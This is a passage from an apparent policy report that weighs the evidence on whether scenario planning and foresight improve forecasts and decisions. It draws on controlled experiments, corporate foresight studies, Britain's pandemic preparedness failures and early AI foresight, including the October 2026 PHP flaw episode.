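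The researchers scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is (*p* − *x*)² + ((1 − *p*) − (1 − *x*))², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a confident wrong one scores close to 2. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not.

| First-year forecasts | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
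|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Working alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Across all the forecasts, people trained in scenario thinking were more accurate than people with no training, and people trained in probability were more accurate than both. Mellers and colleagues dropped the scenario course in the second year and kept the probability course. Their result is consistent with Tetlock's, because their forecasters were taught a technique along with the mistakes people typically make when using it, whereas Tetlock's experts spent their time imagining the scenarios. The questions stayed open for about three months on average, so the improvement may not carry over to forecasts about AI in 2040.

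### Effects on decisions

Most planners use scenarios to choose a course of action, and the experiments on choices are more encouraging than those on probabilities. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, a partial one or a control group. The students who used scenarios were less prone to *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same option as a likely success or a possible failure. Scenarios also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just put a lot of effort into a method may rate its results generously.

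*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) directly compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Those who worked with scenarios more often chose a strategy that performed well across the range of conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. That extra attention is a flaw in estimating probabilities but useful for finding a robust option. A foresight team could therefore collect its probability estimates before the scenario workshop, or from people who did not attend.

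Scenarios may also help people abandon a plan that has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a multi-round strategy game in which they could succeed only by changing course. Players who had analysed multiple scenarios were better at dropping a strategy that had worked earlier. Adaptive preparedness requires a similar ability, though abandoning a policy in public is harder for a minister than changing strategy in a game.

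Phadnis and colleagues provide the best evidence from people with real responsibilities. Three American transport agencies wanted advice on investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, for the next 30 years. Each invited company heads, freight managers and public planners to a day-long workshop. The researchers randomly assigned every expert to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of organisation. At two of the workshops, the experts judged each investment before seeing any scenario, after working on their own scenario, and again after hearing from the other groups.

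At the workshop run for an ocean port, the experts changed 198 of their 285 individual judgements. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1 per cent before the workshop to 81.4 per cent after, because they became surer of some investments and less sure of others.

Whether experts became more or less favourable to an investment depended partly on the scenario. After the experts at the port had worked on only one scenario, 47 per cent of all changed judgements had become more favourable, compared with 63 per cent for investments that the group had found useful in its scenario. This comparison is slightly circular, since each expert had a vote in the group's verdict, but it suggests that whoever picks the scenario has some influence over the advice. A ministry that discussed only a scenario of rapid AI progress would probably become more favourable to investments that look useful in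 that scenario.

Scenarios had the least effect on the most confident experts. Those who began completely certain changed 37 per cent of their judgements, compared with 71 per cent for the whole group.

At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. The share of answers that favoured committing money to specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65 per cent before the exercise to 50 per cent afterwards. Support for a more flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent. But none of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, and a day of discussion without scenarios might have had a similar effect. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than if each pair were independent. Flexibility is also not always an advantage, since a port that sets money aside but never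 orders a crane cannot unload larger ships.

Scenario work can also change how people prefer to make decisions. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016) reports that participants in four companies shifted towards more intuitive styles after the exercise. Participants were not randomly assigned, so other events in those companies could have caused the shift. It is also unclear whether the shift is good for the companies.

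### Do firms that practise foresight perform better?

Experiments can measure a choice made on the same day, but a company wants to know whether foresight helps over several years. Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to Shell, which used it before the 1973 oil crisis and coped well. Judging the method by this one well-known success leaves out the companies that wrote scenarios and did badly.

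Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, followed a larger group of firms over seven years. In 2008 they compared how developed each firm's foresight was with how much it needed, given how complex and volatile its business was. They called firms whose practices matched their needs "vigilant". In 2015 the vigilant firms were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 per cent faster. Firms that fell short of their needs did between 37 and 108 per cent worse.

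These are very large effects for a planning method, and percentages of a growth rate can mislead. If the average firm's value grew by 20 per cent, growth 200 per cent higher would be 60 per cent, which is a large gain but not a tripling of the company's value. Market values are also very uneven, so a few very successful firms can pull up the average of a small group.

Because the study measured foresight in 2008 and performance in 2015, the later profits cannot have paid for the earlier foresight departments. But the vigilant firms may already have been better run, and strong firms can more easily afford staff to think about the future. Phadnis and colleagues raise the same doubt about an earlier study that linked scenario planning to growth and profits.

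A simple example shows how much of the gap selection could produce. Suppose half of all firms are well managed and earn a 12 per cent return, the rest earn 8 per cent, and foresight has no effect on returns. If 60 per cent of the well-managed firms practise foresight but only 20 per cent of the others do, then three-quarters of the firms with foresight are well managed, against one-third of those without it. The average return is 11 per cent with foresight and about 9.3 per cent without, so firms with foresight earn about 18 per cent more even though foresight has no effect. Firms that went bankrupt or disappeared in takeovers before 2015 could distort the comparison further.

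Selection of this kind probably explains some of the reported gains, but nobody can tell from these data how much. Researchers could estimate this better by comparing firms that had similar profits and growth before 2008. Better still, an industry association could offer foresight training to a randomly chosen half of the members who apply, and train the rest two years later.

### Britain's plan for a pandemic

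Britain had thought about pandemics more than most countries. It had a national strategy, ran exercises and ranked a pandemic as its most serious civil risk. Even so, more than 200,000 people in Britain died with COVID-19. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024.

The strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. An influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. The 2017 register allowed for half the population falling ill and up to 750,000 deaths. Its separate entry for new infectious diseases gave an expected toll of several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Officials therefore had no plan for a large outbreak of any disease other than influenza.

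The distinction mattered because the viruses spread differently. Influenza usually makes people ill within about two days, so health workers have little time to find a patient's contacts before those contacts infect others. The 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus and concentrated on coping with its effects. COVID-19 symptoms took about five days to appear, which gave contact tracing a better chance, though people could pass the virus on before feeling ill or without ever doing so. Because the government had planned only to live with the spread, it had given little thought to mass testing, quarantine or lockdowns.

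Exercise Cygnus tested Britain's influenza plan in October 2016. About 950 people from ministries, the health service, local authorities and prisons spent three days responding to an imaginary pandemic in its seventh week. The official report found that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 detailed lessons. For example, participants doubted that social care could look after all the patients hospitals would discharge to free beds.

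By June 2020 officials had completed work on eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus. The board in charge of the follow-up did not meet for about a year from November 2018, while civil servants prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The follow-up did produce draft emergency legislation, which the government used as the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But in the spring of 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes within a month, many without testing them for the virus, and the homes struggled to keep it out.

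The Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Hallett found the 2011 strategy outdated and too rigid, and the system of responsible bodies needlessly complicated. The risk assessment relied too heavily on a single scenario and paid too little attention to preventing a disease from spreading. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge the advice enough. Hallett recommended holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the findings with a plan to act on them. She also recommended outside "red teams" to challenge official thinking and an independent body to check preparedness.

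"The wrong pandemic" is a memorable verdict, but it combines failures that need different remedies.

Choosing the wrong scenario was only partly a failure of imagination. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials had run Exercise Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, which is also a coronavirus. They discussed protective equipment, quarantine and how to collect data on patients' contacts, but the results did not change the government's main plan. Cygnus could not have corrected this because it began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, when containment had already failed. The remedy would have been a wider set of scenarios, including some that started on the first day.

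The lessons on social care were relevant to both viruses. Officials had identified and recorded the problem but had not solved it. More scenarios would not have helped. The government needed to give someone a deadline, a budget and a duty to report publicly on progress.

Britain also lacked capabilities that a better scenario or report would not have supplied without money. In February 2020 its scientific advisers noted that public health staff could trace the contacts of only five new cases a week, and might be able to increase that to 50. The national stockpile contained no gowns for hospital staff, although in June 2019 an advisory group had recommended adding them.

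In 2015, 186 people in South Korea fell ill in an outbreak of MERS. The country then changed its laws so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and by the end of February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day for COVID-19. The comparison suggests that a real outbreak, with patients and angry voters, makes governments more willing to spend money than an imaginary one does. It does not prove that exercises are useless, because the two countries differ in many ways.

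Each failure has a counterpart in AI policy, though the examples here are hypothetical.

| Failure in the pandemic | A similar failure with AI | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The main plan covered only influenza | A jobs plan assumes gradual automation, and a security plan assumes a human attacker | Test each plan against several different crises, including their first days |
| Officials completed 8 of 22 lessons from Cygnus | Players in a game find that nobody knows which data centres run essential services, and nobody makes a list | Give each lesson an owner and a date, and publish progress |
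| Staff could trace five new cases a week | A law allows the government to halt an AI system, but no team can do it at night | Pay for the team and test it without notice |

The pandemic also showed that robust capabilities can be hard to fund. Gowns, spare hospital beds and tracing teams would have helped against many diseases, but Britain was short of them, partly because they look wasteful in an ordinary year. Even if a foresight method identifies such capabilities, a finance ministry still has to pay for them in years when no emergency occurs.

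### What anyone knows about foresight for AI

No controlled study has tested whether foresight about AI leads governments to make better decisions. There are many scenarios, games and expert surveys, but their organisers have mostly reported what participants said or thought. An account of an exercise, such as the Government Office for Science's description of how the health department used its scenarios, shows that officials took part but cannot show what they would have decided without the exercise.

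People who produce AI scenarios also see room for improvement. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* asks governments to combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections that can directly inform decisions. The experiments support this aim but suggest some care over whether the scenarios or the projections come first, since people who have just absorbed a vivid story tend to overestimate its probability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* argues that AI scenarios stay underused because nobody turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do. This is a reasonable diagnosis, but the British pandemic exercises suggest that it is incomplete, since one of them, Cygnus, did produce a list.

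Evidence that foresight has influence is easier to find than evidence that it helps. *AI 2027* reached senior American politicians, but to show that it changed a decision, a researcher would need a record of what those politicians intended beforehand and what they did afterwards. Even if it did change a decision, the new one might be worse.

A trial of whether scenarios improve decisions would not be very difficult. Researchers could randomly give half of a group of officials a set of contrasting scenarios and the other half an ordinary briefing of the same length, then ask them all to choose between several plans for an AI crisis. They would then test each chosen plan against futures that neither half had seen. If 50 per cent of officials given the briefing and 70 per cent of those given scenarios chose a robust plan, a trial with about 93 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance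 of detecting the difference. A civil service college teaches that many people in a year. The trial would only measure choices made in a classroom, so the researchers should also ask six months later whether anyone had changed a real plan.

Real emergencies offer another kind of evidence. One in October 2026 involved PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models (The Next Web, 2026, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*). According to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026), word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

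*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported that in the first days, up to 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Quick repairs, cautious site owners, flaws that were awkward to exploit and luck would all have produced this outcome, so it does not show that preparedness worked. No official review has yet separated these explanations, or established whether any organisation responded faster because it had rehearsed.

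Governments have the records to find out whether rehearsal helps. Each public office could report when it learned of the flaws, when it installed the fix, whether it had to close a service, and whether it had rehearsed for such an event in the previous two years. Offices that rehearse are probably better run anyway, the same problem as with the vigilant firms, but an auditor could allow for this by comparing each office with its own earlier record. If repair time fell from ten days to three in offices that had started rehearsing since the last major software flaw, and from ten to eight in the others, the additional five-day reduction would be reasonable evidence that rehearsal had helped.
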